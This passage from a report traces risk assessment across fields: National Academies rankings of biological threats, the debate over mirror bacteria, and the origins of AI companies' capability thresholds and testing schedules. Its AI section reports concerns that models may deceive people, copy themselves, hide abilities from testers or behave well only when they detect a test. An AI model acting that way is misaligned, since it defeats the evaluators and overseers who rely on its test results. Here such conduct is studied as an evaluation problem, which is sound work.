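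- *Usability of the technology*: how easy it is to use, how fast it is improving, what stands in the way, and whether other technologies make it more powerful.
- *Usability as a weapon*: whether someone could produce and deliver it, how many people it could harm, and how predictable the result would be.
- *Requirements of actors*: the expertise, resources and size of organisation an attacker would need.
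- *Potential for mitigation*: how well defenders could prevent an attack, recognise it, trace it and treat the victims.

The committee members discussed each capability under these headings and then ranked them all against one another:

| Concern | Capabilities | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | Re-creating known viruses; making existing bacteria more dangerous; using microbes to make harmful chemicals inside the body | The technology is widely available, or defences are poorly prepared |
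| Moderate to high | Making existing viruses more dangerous; making chemicals by natural biological routes | Biology and the skill required impose more limits |
| Moderate | Making chemicals by new biological routes; altering the microbes in the body, the immune system or the genome | Knowledge is lacking |
| Lower | Re-creating known bacteria; creating new pathogens | Design and construction are very difficult |
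| Minimal | Human gene drives | They would spread too slowly |

The bottom row is the easiest to check. A gene drive passes a trait to all of a carrier's children. If each couple has two children and carriers usually marry non-carriers, the number of carriers doubles every generation. At that rate, 1,000 carriers would take about 23 generations, or nearly 600 years, to grow to today's world population, and an attacker is unlikely to wait that long.

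The other rows depend much more on judgement. The National Academies did not assign numbers or weights to the factors because they overlap too much. For example, an attack that needs a large organisation is also easier to detect. This avoids false precision, but nobody can recalculate the ranking, and a different committee might have produced a different one. The committee also left out what real attackers want and can do, since assessing that would probably have required secret intelligence. Its ranking therefore compares levels of concern and does not estimate the probability of an attack.

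A table in the study lists what was holding each capability back and which developments might remove the obstacle. Creating a new pathogen ranked low partly because scientists knew too little about what makes an organism viable, and it would move up if they learned more. A company seeking better drugs may unintentionally remove an obstacle to weapons, and the committee marked the developments that commercial demand was likely to drive. It did not try to predict when they would happen.

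This ranking is easier to correct than an ordinary one because it comes with a list of developments that should prompt a revision. The committee added that trial-and-error methods might overcome some obstacles without anyone understanding them first. That point turned out to be relevant to AI, which the table did not mention.

### The reassessment of 2025

Seven years later another committee returned to the subject in the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025). It studied AI tools trained on biological data and left out general chatbots, whose makers were by then setting thresholds of their own. It asked about uplift, meaning how much a technology raises someone's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with doing without it. Its findings on three tasks can be set beside the 2018 expectations:

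| Task | Expectation in 2018 | Finding in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Toxins | High concern about potent molecules that are simple to produce | AI tools can redesign toxins, perhaps well enough to evade safety checks, but the harm would probably stay local |
| More dangerous versions of known pathogens | Limited by poor knowledge of complex traits | AI may predict some specific features, but data are scarce and unreliable |
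| New viruses | Lower concern, because too little is known | No available tool can design one from scratch, and no suitable training data are known |

The 2018 committee had mostly identified the right obstacles. AI had not yet overcome the lack of biological knowledge, which the National Academies now described as a lack of data, and people still had to make and test whatever a computer designed. AI had instead weakened one safeguard, the screening of DNA orders. Companies that sell made-to-order DNA compare each order with known dangerous sequences, but a redesigned toxin may no longer resemble the original. In October 2025, researchers at Microsoft published tests in which screening software missed such designs, along with a fix that caught most of them.

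The comparison is limited because the 2025 committee covered only the technical side and did not rank capabilities again. For a full assessment, it recommended combining its findings with the four factors from 2018.

It also turned the idea of watching obstacles into an "if-then" strategy. If a certain kind of dataset appears, the government should test whether AI models trained on it have gained a dangerous ability and, if they have, assess the risk of weapons and respond. The committee chose data as the early signal because of AlphaFold, an AI model that predicts the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold learned from about 200,000 structures that laboratories had collected over decades, so anyone watching would have seen the data accumulate long before the model existed.

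The finding about new viruses soon needed qualification. In September 2025, six months after the study appeared, scientists at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported that AI had designed complete, working genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They had used a known virus as a template, and most of the designs they tested failed. The result was a long way from a human pathogen, but it was a step towards an AI model that could reliably generate new viruses, which the committee had named as a reason to reassess the danger.

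The if-then strategy is specific enough to be proved wrong, since a dangerous ability might emerge without any of the expected datasets. It should also produce fewer disruptive false alarms than a ban, because the first response to a signal is a test. Its weakness is that someone has to keep watching for signals and then act on them. The 2018 framework left open who would revise the ranking when an obstacle was overcome, and seven years passed before the Academies made another assessment.

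Governments have acted sooner on the physical obstacle. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) describes a White House policy of 5 November 2026 that requires scientists with federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must check both the customer and the sequence. These duties apply to suppliers and their customers, not necessarily to the developers of AI design tools. The policy of July 2026 also does not cover most purely computational research. Both policies therefore depend on stopping a dangerous design before anyone builds it, and on screening software that can recognise a sequence nobody has seen before.

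## Mirror bacteria: an organism assessed before it can be made, 2024–2026

In December 2024, 38 scientists from ten countries warned in *Science* about mirror bacteria, which did not exist and which nobody knew how to make. Their paper, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe et al., 2024), recommended against making them unless compelling evidence showed that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

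### Left-handed and right-handed molecules

Many molecules have a handedness, called chirality: they come in two forms that mirror each other like a pair of gloves. Both forms have the same atoms joined in the same order, but an enzyme that binds one usually cannot bind the other. With minor exceptions, life on Earth makes its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed units. Zhu (2025), a comment in *Nature* by a biologist who makes mirror molecules at Westlake University in China, gives the example of mirror-image glucose. It tastes as sweet as ordinary glucose but provides no calories, because our enzymes cannot break it down.

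A mirror bacterium would have all of these molecules reversed. According to the technical report that accompanied the *Science* article, as quoted by IFLScience, such bacteria should behave just like ordinary ones in isolation, but their interactions with natural life would be "profoundly altered". Evolution works in small steps and could not reverse every molecule at once, so a mirror bacterium would almost certainly have to come from a laboratory.

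### Scientists who changed their minds

The technical report has 24 authors and runs to 299 pages, according to Myers in *Scientists Call for Halt to Creation of Mirror Bacteria*. In Think Global Health, two of the *Science* article's authors write that their group includes two Nobel laureates and 16 members of national academies. Some members had spent years working towards mirror bacteria, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, according to The Express Tribune's *'Mirror bacteria' synthesis could pose threat to humanity, experts warn*. Most of the group at first doubted that the danger was serious. Scientists have little to gain by arguing against their own research goals, so their change of mind is some evidence that the argument is good.

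The basic idea was more than 30 years old. *Opening remarks* (Smith, 2025) quotes a 1992 letter to *Science* that said mirror life "would have built-in immunity to attack from 'normal' life" and urged would-be makers to think about this before they started. The letter seems to have had little effect. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) recounts that in 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million to a team that wanted to build mirror cells and "safely deploy" them.

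A bacterium can do harm simply by growing where nothing stops it. Some people had overlooked this and thought that reversed handedness would make a mirror bacterium safe. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* describes how George Church and Ed Regis, in their book *Regenesis*, proposed mirror life as a self-contained system that would not affect other living things. Church later signed the *Science* warning.

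### Whether anyone could build one

The first premise of the warning is that people could make a mirror bacterium soon enough to matter. Adamala and colleagues estimated that this was at least a decade away and would require large investments and major advances. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* gives researchers' estimates of 10 to 30 years and about half a billion dollars.

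Zhu thinks the prospect is much more remote. His group needed nearly four years to make a single fragment of mirror protein, and a cell has hundreds to thousands of different components. Nobody has yet assembled even an ordinary living cell from its parts, and Zhu would treat the first one as a checkpoint. A mirror version would be far harder to make, so he expects governments would still have time to write rules.

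Adamala and colleagues agree that building a mirror bacterium is harder than anything biological engineers have done. They want to act earlier because researchers working on better drugs or studying ordinary cells are also removing the obstacles to mirror life. Zhu's checkpoint would work only if governments acted promptly when someone reached it, but the US government was slow to respond to the Fink report.

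### Whether immune systems would notice

The second premise is that immune systems would recognise mirror bacteria poorly. Immune cells detect many invaders by binding to their molecules, and they would have trouble binding to mirror-image versions. The best direct evidence comes from experiments on mirror proteins, which resisted being cut into the fragments that alert other immune cells and did not reliably trigger antibodies. Adamala and colleagues thought mirror bacteria would probably evade many immune defences and might cause lethal infections.

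Zhu notes, however, that a whole bacterium also has glycans on its surface, complex carbohydrates that vary more in handedness than proteins do, so immune systems might respond more strongly to a mirror bacterium than to mirror proteins alone. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), the proceedings of a workshop held in Washington in September 2025, records a wide range of opinion on this question. In a talk at the workshop, Kamat (2025) listed defences that should still work, though perhaps more slowly, including the reactive forms of oxygen that immune cells use to damage microbes, and antimicrobial peptides, short protein-like molecules that kill bacteria. According to a sceptic's slides, also from the National Academies, many of these peptides work largely because they carry a positive charge, which has no handedness.

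Another objection in the same slides is that a mirror pathogen would probably be a poor one. Ordinary pathogens attack with molecules that fit particular targets in the human body, and mirror versions of those molecules would not fit.

Adamala and colleagues answer that mirror bacteria might not need such weapons. Ordinary bacteria regularly get through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and the immune system kills them. If it could not kill mirror bacteria, they might multiply until they damaged vital organs. Sweere (2026), in *Innate immune responses to mirror molecules*, compares the likely result with severe human immune deficiencies, which lead to invasive infections even with treatment.

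This answers the objection about weapons well, but not the one about glycans. A patient with an immune deficiency lacks particular defences, and nobody knows whether a mirror bacterium would escape those same defences. The American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) noted that it is uncertain whether the cells that swallow bacteria could take in and kill mirror ones.

### Predators and food

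The third premise is that natural enemies would not keep mirror bacteria in check, and the fourth is that the bacteria would find enough to eat. These premises have to be judged together, because a population grows only if cells divide faster than they die:

net growth rate = division rate − death rate

Adamala and colleagues are most confident that mirror bacteria would resist phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, because a phage needs its host to read its genes and a mirror bacterium could not read them. They are less sure about other threats, and say only that mirror bacteria "may be resistant" to many of the single-celled organisms that eat bacteria and to most of the antibiotics that rival microbes make.

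The premise that a mirror bacterium could find enough food is the weaker one, because the reversal that protects the bacterium also makes many nutrients useless to it. It would have to live mainly on achiral nutrients, such as carbon dioxide, which are identical to their mirror images. Adamala and colleagues reply that *E. coli* and many other bacteria can grow well in the laboratory without chiral nutrients, and that many natural environments, including animals' bodies, contain enough achiral ones.

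Suppose that an ordinary bacterium in some soil divides at a rate of 1 per day and dies at the same rate, so its numbers stay constant. A mirror bacterium with a poor diet divides at only 0.1 per day. If few things kill it and its death rate is 0.05 per day, its numbers double about every two weeks, and one cell has about 80 million descendants after a year. If its death rate is 0.11 per day, the population dies out. These rates are invented, but they show that a slow-growing organism could still spread and that a small difference in its death rate could prevent this.

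The sceptic's slides emphasise competition from ordinary bacteria, which already occupy these places and eat the same achiral nutrients. The article in *Science* claims only that escape from predators "might allow colonization of some external environments", which is compatible with such competition. Participants at the Washington workshop listed survival outdoors among the questions that still lack evidence.

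### Whether anyone could stop the spread

The fifth premise is that people could not control mirror bacteria once released. Laboratories could make the bacteria depend on a chemical that nature does not supply, as Roy Curtiss's group did with *E. coli* in the 1970s. Workshop participants also asked whether a cell modelled on a microbe from an extreme environment would be safer. Adamala and colleagues object that evolution or human error can defeat such safeguards, and that other people could fairly easily remove the safeguards from a safe version once it exists.

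Medicine might protect some people. Ireland reports computer simulations from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, in which few existing antibiotics seemed likely to work. But *Evaluation of antibiotic and peptide vaccine strategies for mirror bacterial infections* predicts that antibiotics and vaccines would offer some limited protection. Nobody could treat every wild animal and plant, however. The technical report, which Hanks quotes, concludes that releasing mirror phages might reduce the bacteria's numbers but would probably not avert the harm.

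Adamala and colleagues wrote that they "cannot rule out" lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. This is much weaker than a prediction, and they gave no probability. Michael Kay, a co-author, said there was not enough information for a definitive estimate of the risk.

Multiplying the probabilities of the separate premises would not reliably give an overall probability. If someone gives even odds that mirror bacteria would evade immune systems and even odds that they would escape predators, the chance of both is one in four when the two are independent, but one in two when reversed handedness decides both. The true figure probably lies between these, because the glycan objection applies to immune systems but not to phages.

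### A hazard that comes with the definition

Analysts could work all this out without a design because much of the danger follows from reversed molecular handedness, which every mirror bacterium would have. No phage that infects ordinary bacteria could infect a mirror bacterium, whichever species its makers copied and however they built it. A designer could remove this resistance only by restoring the normal handedness, and the result would no longer be a mirror bacterium.

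Most hazards depend more than this one on details such as which gene goes into a bacterium or how long and stiff a nanotube is. Even so, the definition of mirror bacteria does not fully determine the hazard. Adamala and colleagues acknowledge that the bacteria would be "as feeble or robust as the strain that served as their template", and a feeble one might not survive in the wild. The argument for banning them all therefore also depends on the claim that anyone who could make a feeble mirror bacterium could later make a robust one. That seems reasonable, but it is a claim about people and technology that chemistry alone cannot establish.

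Engineers have fewer ways to avoid a hazard that follows from a system's definition. Drexler and Phoenix could answer the fear of grey goo by proposing a factory whose machines could not function on their own. For mirror bacteria, the closest equivalent is to make mirror molecules without making a mirror organism. Adamala and colleagues think this would provide nearly all the benefits, and they oppose new restrictions on mirror drugs and most other mirror molecules.

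Symmetry also lets researchers test parts of the argument safely. *Microbial Primer* suggests growing ordinary bacteria on mirror-image nutrients. They should struggle in the same ways a mirror bacterium would on natural nutrients, because the two experiments are mirror images. Researchers can also expose immune cells to mirror molecules. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience told Ireland that whether the immune system would detect mirror bacteria is "the next big thing scientists should be checking". His centre has listed experiments that would not bring mirror life closer.

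### Conferences, funders and a proposed moratorium

The warning drew a quick response. In February 2025, participants at the fiftieth-anniversary Asilomar meeting signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. That June, the Institut Pasteur hosted a conference in Paris. Afterward, the chair of its ethics committee said that research to create mirror life "should not be pursued". Further meetings followed in Manchester and Washington.

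UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium but cannot enforce one. In a brief summarized by United Nations University, the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers rated the risks of mirror molecules as low and those of self-replicating mirror life as extraordinarily high. They called for clear "red lines" and a global forum.

Several American funders have said they will not pay for work aimed at creating mirror life. UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public funder, went less far, adding mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. Ireland reported in February 2026 that the people who wrote the warning knew of nobody still pursuing mirror bacteria, but Fady was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not agreed on a moratorium.

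The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, whose advisory committee consists of 11 of the *Science* article's authors, paid for much of this discussion. It requested the National Academies workshop, sponsored the session at which Sweere spoke, and supported a workshop that Gillum and Daemmrich describe in *A New Social Compact to Grapple with 'Mirror Life'*. The number of meetings is therefore not a good measure of independent agreement, although sceptics did speak in Washington. *Mirror life at the crossroads* reports that speakers at a symposium in Japan still presented the possible benefits of synthesizing mirror life alongside its risks.

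Zhu calls it premature to restrict basic research because of a distant possibility, and compares doing so to banning alternating current long before cities had electricity. Part of his objection is to a wider ban than Adamala and colleagues proposed, since they also want to protect most of the research he defends. They disagree more about the mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the structure that makes proteins. Zhu's group has been trying to build a simplified one since 2016, and he expects it to speed up drug discovery. Some participants in Washington thought that research should perhaps stop short of building one. Fady would prefer that nobody made one, but could accept its use outside cells if nobody ever put it into a cell.

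Alta Charo, a bioethicist who spoke in Washington, said earlier disputes over gene editing showed that a moratorium without criteria for ending it is a veiled call for prohibition. The *Science* article and the Asilomar statement both allow for new evidence, but neither specifies which results would be enough.

### Judging the warning before the organism exists

This warning came very early, at least a decade before the scientists who wrote it thought anyone could make the organism. They named the immune defences, predators and nutrients on which their argument depends. Experiments could refute several of their claims about these, but could hardly refute the statement that a global catastrophe "cannot be ruled out". The mechanism is well supported for phages and much less certain for immune systems.

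The warning about mirror bacteria is untested, but it has already changed decisions. Researchers dropped a goal they had held for years, and funders stopped offering money that had been available in 2019. The 1992 letter made much the same point without this effect, so an early warning was evidently not enough. The later authors had a detailed analysis, and several of them could stop their own work.

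If the warnings about mirror bacteria are wrong, they have probably done little harm so far, because nobody was close to making the bacteria and chemists can make mirror drugs without them. The warnings would do more harm if governments also restricted mirror ribosomes, or if investors began to avoid all mirror-related work.

A false alarm would also be hard to correct. NIH relaxed its recombinant DNA rules after scientists had tested the recombinant organisms. Testing mirror bacteria would require first taking the risk in question, so any case for allowing them would have to rest on experiments with individual mirror molecules and with ordinary bacteria.

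## How AI companies came to write capability thresholds, 2022–2024

Scientists could assess mirror bacteria before anyone had made one, because every mirror bacterium would have the same reversed molecules. An analyst can infer much less from the definition of a large language model. The model is a program that learns from a vast amount of writing to predict what comes next in a text. Its developers then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. They don't program its abilities individually, so they have to discover many of them by testing the model, and some remain unknown for months after it goes on sale.

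### What computing power can predict

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic described the problem in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022). Developers measure a model's overall performance by its loss, which is how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Loss falls predictably as developers add computing power (compute), data and parameters (the numbers that a model learns). Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by about the same percentage. A company can therefore estimate how good a model will be on average before paying to train it.

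Particular abilities improve much less regularly with a model's size than overall performance does. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1 per cent of the time. The version with 13 billion parameters was correct 8 per cent of the time, and the one with 175 billion was correct 80 per cent of the time. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where a season's average is easier to predict than conditions on a given day.

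Some of these jumps may come from the way researchers score models. Suppose a model has to get three digits right, and its chance of success on each digit rises from 20 to 43 to 93 per cent. Its chance of getting all three right is the cube of that, so it rises from 0.8 to 8 to 80 per cent. Researchers at Stanford University argued in 2023 that many reported jumps arise in this way. Measuring the separate steps can therefore help forecasters, but they need to know which steps to measure.

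A model can also have abilities that its developers did not mean to offer. One company adapted GPT-3 for a fantasy game called AI Dungeon, and players found that the right inputs could make it discuss any topic.

Forecasting has improved only partly since then. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) could describe the resources going into AI in some detail, such as the roughly fivefold yearly growth in the compute used to train the largest models, but they found that researchers still could not reliably predict when a model would gain a given ability. Researchers also disagreed about how unpredictable jumps in ability are, and about whether gains in mathematics and programming would carry over to other fields. The overall trend can change too. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on an index of many benchmarks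 began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024.

### From a list of abilities to company policies

If developers can't predict dangerous abilities, they can at least test for them. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, proposed this in May 2023. The group had 21 members, including staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They listed nine abilities to look for:

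- attacking computer systems
- deceiving people
- persuading and manipulating people
- planning political strategy
- obtaining or building weapons
- making long plans and adapting them
- building other AI systems
- telling whether it is in training, under test or in use
- copying itself and continuing to run without human help.

The list resembles the Fink report's seven experiments of concern, but AI developers do not have to guess the results. They can test smaller models before a large training run and partly trained models during it. Shevlane and colleagues wanted developers to delay or pause a run if the test results were worrying enough.

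"Model evaluation for extreme risks" (2023) suggested that a developer reviewing evaluation results should treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misused it or that it pursued harmful goals of its own. Examples of extreme harm included tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

ARC Evals, a testing group now called METR, developed the idea of a responsible scaling policy, in which a developer commits in advance to what it will do if a test finds a dangerous capability. Anthropic, which credited the group with originating the framework, published its own *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) on 19 September. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed in December, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* in May 2024. All three are frontier safety policies, which set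 capability thresholds and the responses to them.

Governments then asked the rest of the industry to do the same. In May 2024, 16 companies, including Meta, Microsoft, xAI and China's Zhipu.ai, signed the UK and South Korean governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each promised that before the next summit, in France in early 2025, it would publish a policy with thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" without adequate safeguards. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The commitments were voluntary, with no penalty for breaking them.

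### What Anthropic took from biosafety

Anthropic modelled its AI safety levels loosely on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous organisms. ASL-1 covers systems that obviously can't cause a catastrophe, such as a program that only plays chess. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its best model at the time, at ASL-2 because the model showed early signs of dangerous knowledge but was too unreliable to help an attacker much. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it had some of the abilities needed to survive and copy itself without human help. Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined but promised to define it before training an ASL-3 model.

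Each level adds precautions to those of the level below, as in a biology laboratory. Anthropic also separated the danger of possessing a model from the danger of using it. Its containment measures mostly protect the model's weights, the file of learned parameters, because a thief who copied them could run the model anywhere. Its deployment measures guard against harmful use by customers and staff.

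Anthropic acknowledged that the comparison with biosafety has limits. The highest biosafety levels cover pathogens that already exist, whereas the higher AI levels were for models that nobody had built. Anthropic called this "building the airplane while flying it". The recombinant DNA guidelines of 1976 are a closer precedent, because they also assigned containment to things nobody had made. NIH could rank an experiment by the species the DNA came from. AI developers have no such guide, so a model's level depends on its test results.

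NIH also accepted a weakened host bacterium as a barrier. The nearest equivalent in AI is training a model to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic did not count such refusals when it assigned a level, because someone who stole the model could almost certainly train them away for less than 1 per cent of the original training cost.

### One threshold in six steps

Google DeepMind defined seven thresholds, which it called critical capability levels. It looked for the main ways a model could cause harm, then for the smallest set of abilities the model would need. One of the seven is "Bio amateur enablement level 1", and the reasoning behind it runs as follows:

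1. *Threat model*: a malicious person without expert training tries to develop and use a known biological agent.
2. *What stops the attacker now*: most non-experts don't know which agents could do great harm, or how to obtain and misuse them.
3. *The ability that would remove the obstacle*: the model can significantly help a non-expert to develop a known biological threat, compared with other means.
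4. *The test*: an "early warning evaluation" checks whether the model is getting close to that ability.
5. *The safety buffer*: the model should set off the warning while it is still a sixfold increase in compute, or three months of further fine-tuning, away from the threshold.
6. *The response*: the company strengthens its protection against theft and misuse. If it isn't ready to do so, it puts further development or deployment on hold.

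The second step is easy to get wrong. If laboratory skill is the main obstacle, a model that supplies only knowledge could cross the threshold without adding much danger.

Google DeepMind did not describe its test, but Anthropic and OpenAI outlined possible ones. Anthropic suggested dividing people with about as much expertise as real attackers into groups with and without the model, and comparing their success. OpenAI sketched a similar experiment in which biology students write instructions using either a search engine alone or a search engine and GPT. Such experiments measure uplift directly, but small ones may be inconclusive. If 5 of 50 people succeed without the model and 10 of 50 succeed with it, the success rate has doubled, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Written instructions also don't show whether the students could carry them out.

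The planned responses to crossing a threshold were the least finished part of these policies. Google DeepMind described five levels of security and four levels of safeguards on use, but had not decided which ones each threshold required. Anthropic was more definite about ASL-3, which would require enough security to make theft of the model unlikely by anyone other than a state or a group with a state's resources. The model would also have to withstand many dozens of hours of attempts by leading experts, on each topic, to get seriously dangerous help from it.

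OpenAI rated each type of risk low, medium, high or critical, both before and after safeguards. It would release a model only if every rating after safeguards was medium or below, and develop it further only if every rating after safeguards was high or below.

### How much time the buffer provides

Anthropic planned to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better training methods as if they were extra compute. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, the time between tests, in years, is

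t = ln 4 ÷ ln g

According to Bengio and colleagues, the compute used for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, and training methods have become two to six times more efficient each year. Multiplying these gives a growth rate of 10 to 30 times a year. The table shows how long each of the three companies' testing intervals would last at that rate.

| Growth in effective compute per year | Test at every 2× (OpenAI) | Test at every 4× (Anthropic) | Test at every 6× (Google DeepMind) |
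|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times (no improvement in methods) | 5.2 months | 10.3 months | 13.4 months |
| 10 times | 3.6 months | 7.2 months | 9.3 months |
| 30 times | 2.4 months | 4.9 months | 6.3 months |

Anthropic and Google DeepMind also planned tests every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and new tools, so at these rates a three-month test would usually come due first.

Anthropic's buffer was larger than its testing interval. A model that only just fails to set off the warning is about a sixfold increase in compute away from the dangerous level. By the next compute-based test, its compute has grown fourfold, leaving a factor of 1.5. At the growth rates above, that remaining increase takes six to nine weeks, during which Anthropic could finish its tests without stopping training. Google DeepMind set both the interval and the buffer at a factor of six, so in the worst case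 a model would reach the threshold just as the next test began. OpenAI tested most often but did not state the size of any buffer.

These figures describe progress across the industry. A single training run can progress faster. If a 100-day run uses compute at a steady rate, its cumulative compute grows fourfold in the last 75 days and by a factor of 1.5 in the last 33.

This approach assumes that abilities grow gradually enough for tests to detect them before they reach a threshold. OpenAI trained each size of GPT-3 on the same amount of text, so the largest version used about 13 times as much compute as the one with 13 billion parameters. Accuracy at addition rose from 8 per cent in the smaller model to 80 per cent in the larger. Testers who checked at every fourfold increase in compute would have had one chance to test between those two points, which would have given some warning if they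 had thought to test addition.

### The first lists as predictions

The first versions of the policies also recorded where each company expected severe danger to come from. Events can now test those expectations.

| Document | Hazards listed | Left out or postponed |
|---|---|---|
| Shevlane and colleagues, May 2023 | The nine abilities above | Harms that depend mainly on social and economic forces; models that do important jobs badly |
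| Anthropic, September 2023 | Misuse for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or computer attacks; models that survive and copy themselves | Misinformation and bias, which it handled elsewhere; harms in which AI plays an indirect part; automated AI research, a provisional idea for ASL-4 |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Computer attacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; autonomy, including AI research | No hazard by name, but a process for finding "unknown unknowns" |
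| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Misuse of autonomous models; biological attacks; computer attacks; faster AI research | AI that acts against people; chemical, radiological and nuclear threats |

All three companies covered biological weapons, computer attacks and models that can act on their own. Anthropic started its work on misuse with biology. Only OpenAI set thresholds for persuasion, and *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that it later moved persuasion out of its framework. None of the three set a threshold for a model's ability to recognise when it is being tested, although Shevlane and colleagues had listed that ability and Anthropic warned that an ASL-4 model might hide its abilities from testers.

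The lists also left out many harms by design. Anthropic's policy covered catastrophes on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and OpenAI's was similar. Fraud, fake intimate images and other harms that build up one victim at a time were therefore unlikely to trigger either policy, however common they became.

Some thresholds are specific enough to check. Google DeepMind gave the example of a model that makes algorithms improve three times as fast, and OpenAI gave the example of one that halves the time skilled attackers need for key tasks. A phrase such as "significantly enabling" is much harder to check, because the company decides afterwards what counts as significant. The companies also made rough predictions about timing. Anthropic thought in September 2023 that its ASL-3 requirements might start to matter within a year or two. Google DeepMind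 aimed to have its framework working by early 2025, well before it expected the risks to arrive.

### Ability, likelihood and harm

Critics object that capability thresholds don't measure risk, because harm also depends on how many people use a model, what they want and what defences they meet. Suppose one user in 10 million would try to carry out an attack with a model's help. If the company released the model to 1,000 vetted researchers, there would almost certainly be no attacker among them. If it released the model to 100 million members of the public, there would be about ten, even though the model's capability level would be the same.

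*Responsible Scaling*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, tentatively suggested tying Anthropic's levels to numerical estimates of the risk a model would pose without safeguards. For example, a company that set its ASL-4 threshold at a yearly risk of one in 10,000 would set ASL-3 at one in a million. Safety engineers have since proposed thresholds based on expected harm.

The best defence of capability thresholds is that developers can test capabilities, while nobody has good data on how many people would attempt a biological attack. The Gryphon study could not even find reliable error rates for laboratory workers. Shevlane and colleagues avoided the problem by assuming misuse, much as American reactor regulators assumed a release of radioactive material without asking which pipe had broken. This assumption is a sensible basis for deciding when to take precautions, but it helps less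 in deciding how many are worth taking. The Seoul commitments left companies free to use risk estimates as well.

### Abilities that the tests miss

A model may also fail a test only because the testers did not ask in the right way. Shevlane and colleagues pointed out that GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that it performed much better when it worked through a problem step by step. They also warned that people might trust the tests too much, and that a model able to recognise a test might behave well only during the test.

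Anthropic accepted that nobody could put a true upper limit on a model's abilities, and tried to make its tests cautious. Its draft test for autonomy had five tasks that would each take a skilled person two to eight hours, such as exploiting a security flaw in a mock website. Testers would fine-tune the model for this kind of work and remove its tendency to refuse. The model would pass a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts, and passing at least half of the tasks would trigger the warning.

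Even this generous rule can fail by chance. A model that succeeds in one attempt in ten will fail all ten attempts about 35 per cent of the time. If it has the same success rate on all five tasks, it will fail to trigger the warning nearly one time in four. More attempts would easily fix this, but they would not help with a model that behaves differently when it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, which makes testing before release less reliable. METR's *Notes* describe a study from November 2026 in which recent models were increasingly able to tell tests of their behaviour from tests of their abilities, often because a situation looked fake.

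If Anthropic found that it had underestimated the abilities of a model already on sale, its policy was to stop offering the model to new customers and check existing uses for serious danger. That limits the damage from a missed ability only if somebody notices the ability before an attacker does.

### Companies as their own judges

Each company wrote its own thresholds, ran most of its own tests and decided what to do about the results. At OpenAI a safety group gave advice, the chief executive or a deputy made the decision, and the board could reverse it. OpenAI planned independent audits, while Google DeepMind said only that it was exploring how to involve outsiders. One critic titled a post on the Effective Altruism Forum *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*. In the 1970s NIH could withhold research grants from biologists who ignored its rules, but in 2024 no funder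 or regulator had comparable power over all the leading AI companies.

Holden Karnofsky, then a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, became the best-known defender of the approach. He was not a neutral observer, since he is married to Anthropic's president and joined the company in 2025. His Carnegie paper *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the basic form: "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place." It adds that a developer should delay deployment if the safeguards aren't ready. The approach is attractive because it lets companies prepare for severe risks without slowing down over dangers that may never appear. It also partly answers Nordmann's complaint about arguments that treat a mere "if" as a reason for urgent action, because companies can put off the most burdensome measures until a test suggests that the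 "if" has come true.

Critics called the policies vague and incomplete. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) replied that companies should treat the policies like AI products, releasing early versions and improving them quickly. He thought this might be the best hope of reducing risk fast enough, since AI was moving so fast. The NIH corrected its recombinant DNA rules gradually, which gives his argument some support.

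But NIH was correcting rules for other people's laboratories, while AI companies revise rules for themselves. A company that can easily fix a bad threshold can also easily relax a good one when it starts to cost money. The Seoul signatories promised to explain any changes in public, and Anthropic promised to record each change before acting on it and to publish test results where possible. Outsiders need both the test results and the reasons for a change to tell whether the company learned something or just found the rule inconvenient.

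## What happened when AI models reached the thresholds, 2025–2026

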